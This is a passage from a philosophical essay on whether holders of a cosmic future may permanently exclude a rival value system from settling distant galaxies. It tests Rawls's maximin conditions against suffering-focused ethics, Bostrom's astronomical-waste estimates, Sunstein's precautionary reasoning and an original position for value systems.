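The condition on gains is harder to satisfy, because V might do an enormous amount of good. One response is that the holders can have a future that is good by ordinary standards without V's help. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that scoring futures as fractions of the best feasible one can make low-scoring futures look barren. A future with a tiny fraction of the attainable value could still be "wildly better than the world today". If that is the guaranteed minimum, risking it for more may look greedy.

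Suffering-focused ethics provides a more theoretical response. Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the term for any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most such views are pluralistic and hold that other things matter too. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. They compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets on possible futures. A few tickets bring something close to utopia, many bring great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more happiness someone requires to counterbalance suffering, the less attractive the lottery becomes. Granting V its galaxies would be a gamble of the same kind.

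A high exchange rate helps with the condition on losses, since it makes the abhorrent outcome worse, but it does not by itself satisfy the condition on gains. A person could count suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness and still badly want a galaxy full of happy people if nobody had to suffer for it. To satisfy both conditions, the holders must also believe that creating additional happy beings matters little in its own right. One argument for this belief is that nobody is missing out in an empty galaxy, whereas a galaxy of tormented minds contains victims. Holders who accept this already have nearly everything they want and stand to lose a great deal. But a pluralist could accept the high exchange rate and still deny that creating additional happy beings matters little.

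Althaus and Gloor urge people who want to reduce suffering to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future, because both sides would gain from cooperating and because other values often have their own legitimacy. They do not use their premise to argue for exclusion.

### McKinnon's arguments about climate

The nearest published model for excluding V comes from climate ethics. Catriona McKinnon's *Runaway climate change* (2009) defends drastic precautions against climate catastrophes that are scientifically plausible but have no known probability. She compares the worst cases of taking precautions and doing nothing. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", governments take precautions that turn out to be needless, wasting money that could have done good elsewhere. In "Methane Nightmare", they do nothing, and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible.

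The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments McKinnon gives for taking the precautions. One, the "playing safe" argument, extends Rawls's difference principle to future generations. The victims of Methane Nightmare would suffer a far greater injustice than anyone in Unnecessary Expenditure, so governments must guard against Methane Nightmare even though they do not know how likely it is. Maximin and the difference principle work together here, because the plight of the worst-off people makes the worst case so bad. Holders of the view could likewise argue that minds tormented in V's galaxies would be far worse off than followers of V who received no galaxies.

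McKinnon considers her other argument more fundamental because it does not depend on a particular view of fair distribution. Adapting Rawls's idea of the strains of commitment, she argues that people should not impose on future generations conditions that they could not agree to themselves and that would undermine the possibility of justice. Nobody could agree to be a mind in a galaxy-sized hell, so the holders should not risk creating one.

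The analogy is weak when it comes to the losses that precaution can cause. A society can recover from wasting money, but wrongful exclusion could permanently forfeit most of the good that was attainable. V's followers might also say that they could never agree to permanent exclusion.

It also matters who bears the burden of caution. The encyclopedia describes a related argument by Simon Caney, who holds that strict climate policy need not deprive anyone of their human rights, at least if affluent people carry it out. He objects to the alternative partly because the affluent would get nearly all the benefits of the gamble while others bore the risk. Holders who exclude V would protect possible victims, as Caney wants, but V would bear almost all of the burden, since the holders hardly want the distant galaxies themselves.

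McKinnon can also draw on climate science to show that the catastrophe she describes is plausible. No comparable science predicts how a value system will behave after a million years. This ignorance helps holders of the view meet the condition on probabilities, but it makes the realism requirement harder to meet.

### What the holders could say about V

Suppose holders of this view raise the example's score for excluding V when V is right from 1 to 80, because they think a good civilisation close to home achieves most of what matters. Suppose also that the −200 consists entirely of suffering and that they count suffering ten times as heavily, so it becomes −2,000. If V must be either right or abhorrent, excluding V has the higher expected value whenever the chance that V is abhorrent exceeds the figure in this table.

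| | Excluding V scores 1 if V is right | Excluding V scores 80 if V is right |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts once | 24% | 5% |
| Suffering counts ten times | 4% | 0.7% |

With both revisions, the holders need only believe that the chance of disaster is above 0.7 per cent, so the condition on probabilities can have the minor role that Rawls gave it.

People who hold this view would still reject limited inclusion, even with an AI guard on every probe. If there is a credible chance that the guards will fail, the worst outcome is still −2,000, and under maximin it doesn't matter how much less likely the guards have made it.

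The 80 is the weak point because it belongs to the column in which V is right, and V may be right that filling distant galaxies with good lives matters enormously. If so, a comfortable civilisation near home is still worth 1, however contented its members are. The holders can write 80 only if they are confident that V is wrong about this, but then they are claiming to know part of the answer to a moral question they said they could not answer. Revising the −200 has a similar problem, since counting suffering ten times as heavily is also a moral judgement that could be mistaken.

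### Turning the argument on the holders

The holders cannot give reliable odds on their own values after a million years of reflection either, though they have been treating themselves as safe. They might run their economy on suffering minds without caring, much as people have farmed animals, and they too could make threats. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that danger also comes from confident worldviews whose adherents see them as universal and benevolent, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. If unknown odds and a terrible worst case are enough to disqualify a value system, the holders should exclude everyone, including themselves, which would leave the universe empty.

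The holders might reply that maximin compares options, and that their own faults are present whether or not they include V. Suppose they could turn out as abhorrent as V and produce a future worth −200 on their own. The worst outcome of excluding V is then −200, while the worst outcome of including it might be −400, with both groups filling their territory with suffering. Exclusion is still the maximin choice. But −200 is not a satisfactory minimum, so the condition on gains fails and the holders lose Rawls's justification for using maximin.

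Their best reply is to distinguish between value systems on the evidence. According to Hopster, the philosopher Henry Shue calls the demand for credible threats an "anti-paranoia requirement". Under this requirement, the holders could exclude a value system only if they could trace a specific route from its present commitments to disaster. Such a route could start from a doctrine of eternal punishment, indifference to the suffering of the minds the value system creates, or a habit of carrying out threats. The holders could judge whether a route exists without assigning it a probability, so they could keep the condition on probabilities. If they passed the test themselves and V failed it, they would again have a satisfactory minimum and a principled reason for treating V differently.

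Few existing groups would pass. In the survey on hell, more than one person in ten endorsed eternal torment, and indifference to animal suffering is even more common. Holders drawn from the same population would probably have to bind themselves to a ban on extreme suffering whose enforcement they could not later switch off. If they trusted such a ban to keep their own descendants safe, they would have to explain why V could not have its galaxies under the same ban.

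## The view that forgone value defeats the second condition

Rawls's second condition, on gains, holds only if the holders would miss little by settling for the guaranteed minimum. Many people who think about the long-term future believe the holders would miss nearly everything. They usually argue both that V could add an astronomical amount of value and that the future the holders can be sure of without V is poor.

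Either of these claims can be true without the other, though people often treat them as the same. The researcher who could leave a secure, pleasant job to look for a cure has much to gain even though her minimum is good. A prisoner who can swap a damp cell for a slightly drier one has a very bad minimum and little to gain.

The claims also affect Rawls's two wordings of the condition differently. A large enough gain can by itself make the original version fail, but the restated version fails only if the minimum is poor. The researcher, unlike the prisoner, meets the restated version.

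### Bostrom's estimates

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that roughly 10^38 human lives go unlived for each century that people delay settling space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars. Advanced machinery around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17, which allows 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in total. He set aside a published estimate of 10^46 because it assumed far more efficient technology than anyone knows how to build.

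Bostrom gave a figure that includes only biological humans, for people who doubt that a simulated mind would have a life worth counting. At ten billion people per star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. The supercluster is only a small part of what a civilisation could reach.

Bostrom converted numbers of lives into amounts of value by assuming that the lives would be worth living and that a happy life counts for no less because many others exist or because it comes later. He thought these assumptions could be relaxed a little. For instance, part of a future's value might come from its variety, which would grow more slowly as the population increased. The loss would still be enormous if another significant part of that value kept adding up across lives.

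The loss looks different to someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means, which is close to the thought behind Rawls's condition on gains. But he added that future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, whose benefits might not diminish so quickly.

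Bostrom, writing about delay, concluded that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so by his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, the loss from keeping V out of the distant galaxies for 10,000 years while the holders studied it would be equivalent to no more than about a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. Keeping V out forever would lose everything good it might have built there. The argument from astronomical value is therefore a strong objection to excluding V permanently, but only a weak one to making it wait.

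### Why the guaranteed minimum may be poor

In the example of V, exclusion guarantees the holders a future worth only 1 out of 100. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) explains how to interpret such scores. A future is worth 1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the best future and a 99 per cent chance of extinction. Holders who accept the score must therefore prefer a 2 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to the future that exclusion guarantees them. Anyone who recoils from that gamble has a reason to score the guaranteed future higher, although this reaction may be mistaken if V is right about ethics.

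A future can score low and still be a good place to live. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live more or less as they like. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. But suppose this utopia stayed within the solar system. On a linear view, where twice the resources are twice as good if people use them well, it would be worth less than a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only a twenty-billionth of the attainable value. That is five billionths of a point on the example's scale, so the holders' score of 1 seems too high.

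If the score is low only because the future is small, the guaranteed minimum could still be satisfactory in Rawls's sense. This fits Moorhouse's warning in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* against treating low-scoring futures as barren. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's parties are not envious and care about how much they receive in absolute terms. Similarly, a good future does not become bad because a much larger one was possible. The argument against maximin would then have to rest on the astronomical gain, without also claiming that the minimum is poor.

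The holders in the example are worse off than that, because if V is right, they are wrong about what is good, and such a mistake could easily go unnoticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with moral catastrophes such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong.

A rich and contented civilisation could make new mistakes of this kind. It might own digital minds as people now own software, and those minds might greatly outnumber their owners and be far worse off than they could have been. It might also fill its territory with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. If these things matter in themselves, such a civilisation would lack nearly everything of value. If only experience matters, a civilisation that devoted its resources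 to friendship and knowledge would have wasted most of them. V's followers could be the people who had noticed the mistake. Excluding them would then secure a minimum that the holders wrongly consider satisfactory.

This argument doesn't depend on there being billions of galaxies, since a civilisation confined to one planet could make the same mistakes. It is the better objection to Rawls's restated condition. Still, giving V distant galaxies would raise the value of the whole future by adding something good elsewhere, but it would not correct what the holders were doing at home and would do little for the digital minds they own.

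### Bostrom on maximin

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. A future stuck at 1 out of 100 seems to fit the second part of this definition. The holders might exclude V to be safe and, if V was right, cause an existential catastrophe.

In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom proposed an alternative to maximin called maxipok, a rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thought maximin had absurd implications for such risks. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction, because a physical catastrophe that began long ago in a remote galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. If extinction is the worst outcome of every option, following maximin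 would mean choosing whichever option would be best if extinction were about to happen, so everyone should enjoy the present and disregard the future.

Gardiner's realism requirement might block this conclusion by removing such remote possibilities from the table. Bostrom's point also doesn't change the advice in the original example, where including V could lead to something much worse than extinction. It matters in the milder version, where the worst V could do is leave the universe empty. Maximin recommended exclusion there because a future worth 1 is better than one worth 0. But the holders might also go extinct before they built anything. If they count that possibility, the worst outcome is 0 whether or not they include V, and maximin no longer gives them a reason to exclude it.

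Maxipok avoids this problem because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, but it does not distinguish a merely OK future from a superb one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures all fell near one of two extremes in value. If many futures fall between the extremes, a chooser also has to care about how good the survivors' future is, which is the same concern that leads people to object to exclusion.

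### Rawls's own counterexample

In the table that Rawls used to show where maximin goes wrong, the risky option pays 0 or n, and the cautious option, which maximin always selects, pays 1/n or 1. Let p be the probability of the second circumstance, in which the risky option pays n. The expected value of the risky option is pn, and that of the cautious option is (1 − p)/n + p. The risky option has the higher expected value when

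p > 1/(n² − n + 1).

| n | Guaranteed minimum | Largest possible payment | Risky option has the higher expected value if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | about one in a million |

At n = 1,000, maximin selects the cautious option even if the chance of winning 1,000 is one in two, and that choice is hard to justify.

But the table does not isolate the effect of a large gain. As n grows, the guaranteed minimum shrinks towards zero. That minimum is only 1/n better than the risky option's worst outcome, so the loss that caution prevents shrinks too. When n is 1,000, the condition on losses fails along with the condition on gains.

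A small change separates these effects. Suppose the cautious option always pays 1, which is enough for a comfortable life, while the risky option still pays 0 or n. The risky option then has the higher expected value when p is above 1/n. At n = 1,000 the threshold is one in a thousand, about a thousand times higher than in Rawls's table. Someone with a comfortable life might also refuse this gamble when p is well above one in a thousand without seeming foolish. Much of the force of Rawls's counterexample therefore comes from the cautious option's poor minimum, and less comes from the size of the prize than it appears.

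Holders of this view cannot simply adopt the verdict on Rawls's table, because the worst outcome of his risky option is 0. If the worst outcome were −200, as it might be if V is included, then with n = 95 the risky option would need about a 68 per cent chance of success to have the higher expected value. For a 1 per cent chance to be enough, n would have to be nearly 20,000.

### Whether Rawls's replies work for galaxies

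Rawls introduced his table while defending the difference principle. Critics found it strange that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars could depend on whether the worst-off gained or lost a penny. He compared this objection to the difficulty with maximin, and his replies are about societies.

One reply is that what people can expect in a society depends on rules that affect everyone's prospects together, so nobody can raise one person's expectations to any level while holding another's fixed. Social justice is therefore not a matter of handing out arbitrary amounts of money, property or anything else to given individuals. Dividing galaxies is much closer to that kind of problem, which Rawls was setting aside. The galaxies already exist, so nobody has to be paid to produce them, and the holders could give V one of them or a billion. They can't hand out value in the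 same way, since it depends on what V does with the galaxies, but that doesn't limit how much value could be at stake.

Rawls also argued that the real options are too restricted for extreme payoff tables to arise. In a competitive economy with an open class system, higher incomes mostly cover the cost of training or meet the needs of organisations, and they tend to fall as more people acquire the relevant skills. Equal liberties and fair opportunity narrow the gaps further. No such process applies to galaxies, because education can't increase their supply, and defence dominance could make an unequal division last.

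Rawls's assumptions about the people involved may fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what he called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. People have roughly similar abilities, and each is vulnerable to the united force of the others. Resources are moderately scarce, with enough for everyone's basic needs but not for everything everyone wants. A group that controls the whole cosmic future might be vulnerable to nobody, so it would have no need to cooperate with V. The holders could restrict the options, for example by guaranteeing V some galaxies, which might also give them a better worst case. But they would have to choose to do so, whereas Rawls could rely on the ordinary working of an economy.

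Rawls's remaining reply addresses the view, held by some philosophers, that basic moral principles should hold in every possible world. He objected that this would turn moral philosophy into an "ethics of creation", a study of how an all-powerful god might choose the best of all possible worlds, which he thought was probably beyond human comprehension. He held that a choice is well defined only if natural laws and other constraints limit the options and the choosers already have some inclinations.

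The holders partly meet these requirements. They can't change the speed of light or the number of galaxies, and they have values of their own. But they or V might decide what kinds of minds will exist and what those minds will want, whereas Rawls took the general facts of human psychology as given. This reply is stronger than the others, but it doesn't help people who want to exclude V. If the choice is beyond comprehension, the holders don't know the worst outcome of excluding V either, and they need to know it to apply maximin.

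Elsewhere in the book, Rawls made a concession that is useful to those who stress forgone value. He explained that the parties would be reluctant to take great risks because they are choosing for their descendants as well as for themselves. But he wrote that they would take such risks if they had no way to avoid the uncertainty, or if "the probable gains, as estimated by objective information" were so large that their descendants would think it irresponsible to have refused, even if the gamble turned out badly.

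Rawls therefore did not think a chooser should always ignore large gains, but his exception covers only gains that objective evidence makes probable. Although astronomers can provide such evidence about the number of galaxies, nobody can provide it about whether V would do anything good with them, so however many galaxies there are, the exception does not apply.

### Sunstein on miracles

Maximin can also go wrong in ordinary regulation, where regulators have limited options and powers. Sunstein argues that it faces serious problems when eliminating the worst case would also eliminate large benefits or possible "miracles". For example, preventing every worst case associated with artificial intelligence would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

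Sunstein thinks regulators can often take such gains into account without knowing any probabilities. They can ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin. Suppose allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year or a net loss of 10 million, compared with banning it. Under maximin, they would ban it. But they might reasonably reject the ban if a loss of 10 million dollars is not very important. When the downsides are roughly equal and one option has an immeasurably better upside, Sunstein even sees a case for maximax, the rule that selects the option with the best possible outcome.

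Sunstein also argues that a society that spent heavily to eliminate every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to deal with other serious dangers, including some that were 90 per cent likely. The harm from excluding value systems could add up in a similar way. Suppose ten rival value systems each have a 5 per cent chance of being right, and at most one of them can be. Excluding any one would probably do little harm, but excluding all ten would have a 50 per cent chance of shutting out the right one. The risks of including all ten would also add up, so this is an argument for judging the cases together and does not by itself favour either policy.

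Sunstein's approach less clearly favours including V. He cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who held that maximin is appropriate when the options have the same best outcomes. In the example of V, the best outcomes are nearly the same, at 90 under exclusion and 95 under inclusion, while the worst are 1 and −200. Exclusion therefore gives up little in the best case, and maximin looks sensible.

Those who stress forgone value can reply that the best outcomes of inclusion and exclusion occur in different circumstances. Exclusion leads to a future worth 90 only if V is wrong. If V is right, exclusion leads to a future worth 1, and the holders lose 94 points that a comparison of best outcomes would miss. Rawls's condition covers this loss because it concerns gains above the guaranteed minimum. The reply is good, but anyone who compares the options circumstance by circumstance must also compare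 them where V is abhorrent, and there inclusion is 290 points worse than exclusion.

The example therefore contains both a possible miracle and a possible catastrophe. Sunstein does not claim to have a rule for the hardest cases, and he accepts that nobody has proved maximin irrational. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, even at the risk of taking too many precautions.

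### What follows if the condition fails

If the condition on gains fails, the holders can no longer rely on Rawls to justify maximin. They might still defend the rule, but they would need their own argument that the condition is too strict and that a chooser may give up important gains to avoid a disaster. Sunstein recognises this option but thinks the claim is far from obvious.

Rejecting maximin would not show that the holders should include V, because more galaxies would allow V to do more harm as well as more good. If the amounts at stake in the example doubled, the holders would have 188 points to gain if V was right and 580 to lose if it was abhorrent. Exclusion would still have the higher expected value whenever the chance that V was abhorrent exceeded about 24 per cent. An astronomical future makes the decision more important, but it makes the decision easier only if there is some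 reason to think that the possible good grows faster than the possible harm.

The holders might also agree that including V is the better gamble and still refuse to take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the more valuable prospect is not always the one a person ought to choose, since it may be wrong to take large risks on behalf of others. This could be a reason to exclude V, to protect the minds that might suffer in its galaxies. But exclusion also imposes a risk on others. If V is right, its followers and everyone who would have lived well in those galaxies lose their chance without having had a say.

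## The view that the conditions hold and favour a guaranteed share for each

Maximin is compatible with including V, because exclusion also has a worst case. It falls on the followers who get nothing and on anyone they would have protected. If that outcome is bad enough, maximin supports giving every value system a share. Rawls's defence of religious freedom contains much of what this argument needs.

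### Equal liberty of conscience

Rawls used "equal liberty of conscience" to mean that everyone has the same freedom to hold, practise and examine religious, moral and philosophical convictions. His parties refuse to gamble with this freedom because they may have obligations they must stay free to honour. Rawls thought they should refuse even if each was more likely than not to be in the majority.

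This reasoning closely fits Rawls's conditions for maximin, because a believer who is free to live by her faith would gain little from the power to suppress other faiths and would find persecution intolerable.

A utilitarian might tell the parties that they need no guarantee of liberty, because under reasonably favourable conditions suppressing a faith never increases overall satisfaction. Rawls answered that by guaranteeing it outright, the parties lose nothing if this claim is true and could avoid a great loss if it is false.

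In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1982), Rawls admitted that his main ground for liberty of conscience is, strictly speaking, "not an argument". It draws attention to the position of someone who must protect a firmly held conviction without knowing what it is. This will not persuade anyone who believes that all human interests can be traded off at some rate of exchange, and Rawls accepted that the discussion then reaches an impasse. Some candidates for a share of space, including many utilitarians, hold this belief.

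### An original position for value systems

Suppose that before anyone settles space, each value system sends a representative to a meeting that will choose a permanent rule for dividing the galaxies. Behind a veil of ignorance, the representatives don't know which system they speak for, how many followers it has or how powerful those followers are. They do know general facts, such as roughly how many galaxies are within reach.

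Part of this veil already exists, because nobody knows which value systems will be powerful when the first ships leave. Similarly, RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) points out that nobody yet knows which nation or company will be the first to profit from mining in space, and that people who write the rules afterwards will favour themselves. If commercial mining of the moon had been possible in 1966, the diplomats drafting the Outer Space Treaty would have had the same bias. The followers of each value system do know what they believe, however, so they would have to imagine not knowing it.

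In a simple example, ten value systems divide resources under one of two rules. Under "winner takes all", the most powerful system gets everything. Under "equal shares", each gets a tenth. Each representative scores the result by the standards of the system she speaks for, from 0 if it gets nothing to 100 if it gets everything. On a linear view, a tenth of the resources is worth 10. On a satiable view, where a modest amount of resources is enough to achieve nearly all possible value, a tenth might be worth 99.

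| Rule | Satiable view | Linear view | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 or 0 | 100 or 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 99 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin selects equal shares. If a representative knew that her value system was satiable, her situation would meet Rawls's conditions almost perfectly, because she could gain one point or lose 99 by gambling. Forethought notes that, on many views of this kind, a small fraction of all resources could bring about a near-best future, and it recommends aiming for that.

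A representative who knew that her system was linear would have 90 points to gain, so for her the condition on gains is doubtful. But she would not need maximin to accept equal shares. If she assumes that all ten systems are equally likely to win, which Rawls would not allow, winner takes all gives her a one-in-ten chance of scoring 100. Its expected value is therefore 10, the same score that equal shares guarantee. Since the representatives don't know which kind of view they speak for, equal shares are better by both maximin and expected value.

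Dividing resources according to what each value system wants could improve on equal shares. *Stratified Utopia* proposes giving nearby resources to "mundane" values, such as raising children, and distant ones to "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing. It supposes that people's mundane values could be 99 per cent satisfied with 1 per cent of the cosmos. Suppose eight of the ten systems are satiable and would each score 99 with a hundredth of the resources. The two linear systems could then have 46 per cent each, and the worst outcome would rise from 10 to 46. If all ten systems were linear, no such improvement would be possible. The essay gives its proposed arrangement only about a 5 per cent chance of coming about, partly because mundane values might become more ambitious on reflection.

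### Where the analogy strains

The parties in Rawls's argument secure basic liberties, and a right to a galaxy is not obviously one of them. In the 1982 essay, Rawls counted the right to hold personal property among the basic liberties, because people need some material independence, but he left out the right to own natural resources. He thought people should settle that later, when they know more about their society. He also distinguished liberty from its worth to a particular person, which depends on her means. A church that believes it must build a cathedral is free to do so, but it isn't entitled to the stone. Similarly, V's followers could have full liberty of conscience on Earth, with the freedom to worship, publish and recruit, and still have no galaxies.

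Defenders of inclusion can reply that excluding V is more like forbidding the cathedral than refusing to pay for it. Nobody made the galaxies or has settled them yet. If V's followers believe they have a duty to fill empty space with good lives, the holders are stopping them from carrying it out. This is a good objection to total exclusion, but it shows only that V should be free to settle something. How much V should get is a question about distribution, and Rawls conceded that his case for the difference principle was less evident than his case for the liberties.

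Rawls's parties also represent persons, whereas the representatives at the meeting speak for doctrines. Rawls pointed out that people need the freedom to revise their convictions and to make mistakes, and that they may want to hold a belief because they have examined it themselves. A representative who spoke only for a doctrine would have no reason to protect that freedom and might ask for a galaxy that nobody could leave, but one who spoke for its followers would insist on a way out. Giving shares to doctrines also creates a counting problem, because a church could claim a hundred shares by splitting into a hundred sects.

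It is therefore better for the representatives to speak for people, including those who will be born in each system's territory. But a moral view with no followers would then have nobody to speak for it, even if it were correct.

It is also hard to measure what the representatives have secured. Rawls compared people's positions by their shares of primary goods, such as liberties and income, which are useful for almost any aim. Kis (2002) argues in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the veil needs these goods to be neutral between people's preferences but cannot make them so. Galaxies are even less neutral, and a share of them is not a satisfactory minimum for people who care mainly about what happens outside it. Some religious people care about Jerusalem or the Ganges, for which no distant galaxy is a substitute. Someone who wants the stars left untouched gains little from owning a tenth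 of them if others build on the rest. Someone who thinks that most wild animals live miserable lives might consider a neighbour's galaxy full of jungles a catastrophe.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a related problem for Rawls, which the course handout *Hart on Rawls on Liberty* presents as the question of which worst outcome is best. In a society that has given up political liberties for greater wealth, the worst-off person is someone anxious to exercise those liberties, whereas in a society that has kept them, it is someone who cares more about wealth. The representatives could not apply maximin until they had decided how to compare these losses.

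Followers of some value systems want power over everyone else. Rawls considered sects that regard divine law as absolute and so cannot accept any principle that limits their claims. He thought he did not need to refute them. If people can agree on any principle at all, he argued, it must be equal liberty, because nobody can expect others to accept less. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for special treatment, but it does not make the minimum satisfactory for people who believe that the whole universe must obey their god. Although these believers would be bitterly disappointed when the veil lifted, their representative behind it would still choose equal shares, because she might equally be representing people who would have to obey someone else's god.

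### One chooser who may be wrong

A single chooser who is morally uncertain has reason to worry about exclusion even without an imaginary meeting, because she may be shutting out the only people who could have told her about a terrible mistake. The holders might object that they learn little from such a meeting because they know who they are and what they believe, but this reason still applies to them, since they do not know whether they are right.

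The danger is greatest when only V's followers recognise some class of victims. Forethought argues that societies made great progress against discrimination and cruelty because the victims persuaded, protested and went on strike. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot do any of these things. Digital minds might not be able to either. Their makers could design them never to complain, and even to enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them. Other digital minds might suffer with no way to show it.

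In the original example, wrongly excluding a value system wastes nearly everything but creates no victims, so the future scores 1. Suppose instead that the holders' economy runs on vast numbers of digital minds in agony, and that only V's followers would recognise this and stop it. If V is right, excluding it might then lead to a future worth −300. The rest of the table stays the same.

| | V is right | V is mistaken but harmless | V is abhorrent | Worst outcome |
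|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude V | −300 | 90 | 90 | −300 |
| Include V | 95 | 88 | −200 | −200 |

Maximin now selects inclusion, because its worst outcome is −200 and exclusion's is −300. Expected value also shifts towards inclusion. If V is either right or abhorrent, exclusion has the higher expected value only when the chance that V is abhorrent is above 395/685, or about 58 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent in the original example.

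Maximin's answer depends entirely on which imagined worst case is worse. If the new number were −199, the rule would still select exclusion, but at −201 it would select inclusion. Nobody can estimate how bad such futures would be precisely enough to settle which is worse.

These numbers do not satisfy Rawls's conditions either, because a guaranteed minimum of −200 is far from satisfactory. To meet the conditions, defenders of this view need limited inclusion with an enforced ban on creating suffering. Suppose that under such a ban the future scored 85 if V was right, 88 if V was harmless and 70 if V was abhorrent. The guaranteed minimum would be 70. The other options could gain at most 25 points and would risk outcomes at least 270 points worse. If the holders had no reliable probabilities and the ban had no credible way to fail, all three conditions would plausibly hold.

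Rawls gives the holders another reason to be careful. He imagines a father justifying his choice of principles to his son, and says that a choice affecting other people's liberty should, if possible, seem reasonable to them once they come of age. The holders' descendants might come to agree with V. If the holders had permanently excluded V, these descendants could believe they had a duty to use galaxies that the holders had already given up.

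### How a minority could help the victims

The score of 95 for including V assumes that V's followers can help the digital minds, but those minds belong to the holders, and V has only distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, the minority who do care could still improve it considerably by bargaining with the majority, provided that the improvements require little sacrifice.

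If humane treatment would cost the holders 1 per cent of their economic output, V's followers would have to offer them something they valued more. But the holders hardly want the distant galaxies, so V's followers might not get much in exchange for them. A small share close to home, or a vote on how the holders treat digital workers, could do more for the victims than a billion remote galaxies. The size of a guaranteed share therefore matters less for this purpose than whether it contains anything the other groups want.

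Bargaining also works only if someone who recognises the victims takes part. Forethought warns that when few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to be represented among them. If one person in a million held that view, a random group of a thousand rulers would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including anyone who did, while a random group of three million would have a 95 per cent chance. Rulers do not come to power at random, but someone who cannot tell which view is correct has good reason to want many views represented.

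Many people might instead care about the victims only slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations, but she values the simulations a thousand times as much. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain by her own standards.

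Decent treatment of digital minds could be another good of this kind. But each person would rather let the others pay, so the essay suggests combining widely shared power with a government that can tax people to fund what they vote for. Dividing space into a million independent territories would make this harder. The essay also warns that people might share bad goals, including sadism.

### Cruel value systems

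Guaranteeing every value system a share would give one to those whose followers want others to suffer. These followers might fill their galaxies with victims or threaten their neighbours. An unconditional guarantee could therefore bring about the outcome that people who hold this view want maximin to prevent.

Defenders can reply that the representatives would never agree to this. If they speak for everyone who will live under the arrangement, any of them could turn out to be speaking for a victim. They would guarantee each group a share and forbid anyone to use it for cruelty. Rawls limits his liberties similarly. A society may restrict a liberty to protect liberty, although he thought it should tolerate even an intolerant sect that endangered nobody's freedom. Religious associations may run their own affairs, but only if their members are really free to leave.

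As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls's principles of justice determine from the outset which aims are permissible. A group that wanted only to cause suffering would receive a share it could not use as it wished, which it would consider little better than exclusion. Defenders have to accept this limitation. They can guarantee a share to the people who hold a value system, but the terms may rule out what those people most want to do.

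Rawls would restrict liberty of conscience only when harm to public order is reasonably certain or imminent, and only on evidence that everyone can accept. Jean-Jacques Rousseau would not have tolerated religions that teach there is no salvation outside the church, because he thought people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned. Rawls replied that experience had not borne this out. By his standard, nobody would lose a share merely for telling a survey that hell should exist. But a government on Earth can wait until harm is imminent and then send the police. If nobody can retake a fortified galaxy, limits on settlers have to be in force before they leave.

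Someone then has to decide who counts as a victim. If the holders write the ban, it will protect the beings they already recognise and may omit the digital minds whose suffering only V's followers would have noticed. If every value system can add to the list, some will add beings that the others think feel nothing, and some may count bringing anyone into existence as cruelty. Together, these additions could forbid nearly every use of the galaxies. Defenders would need a rule for which additions to accept, and would have to write it without knowing which value system is right about the victims.

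## The view that maximin is the wrong rule in any case

Supporters of the last three views disagree about V, but they all think it is worth asking whether Rawls's conditions hold. Many economists and decision theorists would see no need to ask. They think it is a mistake to judge options only by their worst outcomes, and that wherever maximin leads to a good choice, a better rule would lead to the same one.

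### Harsanyi's two jobs

The economist John Harsanyi made this case most forcefully. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine living in New York and getting two job offers at once. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying there.

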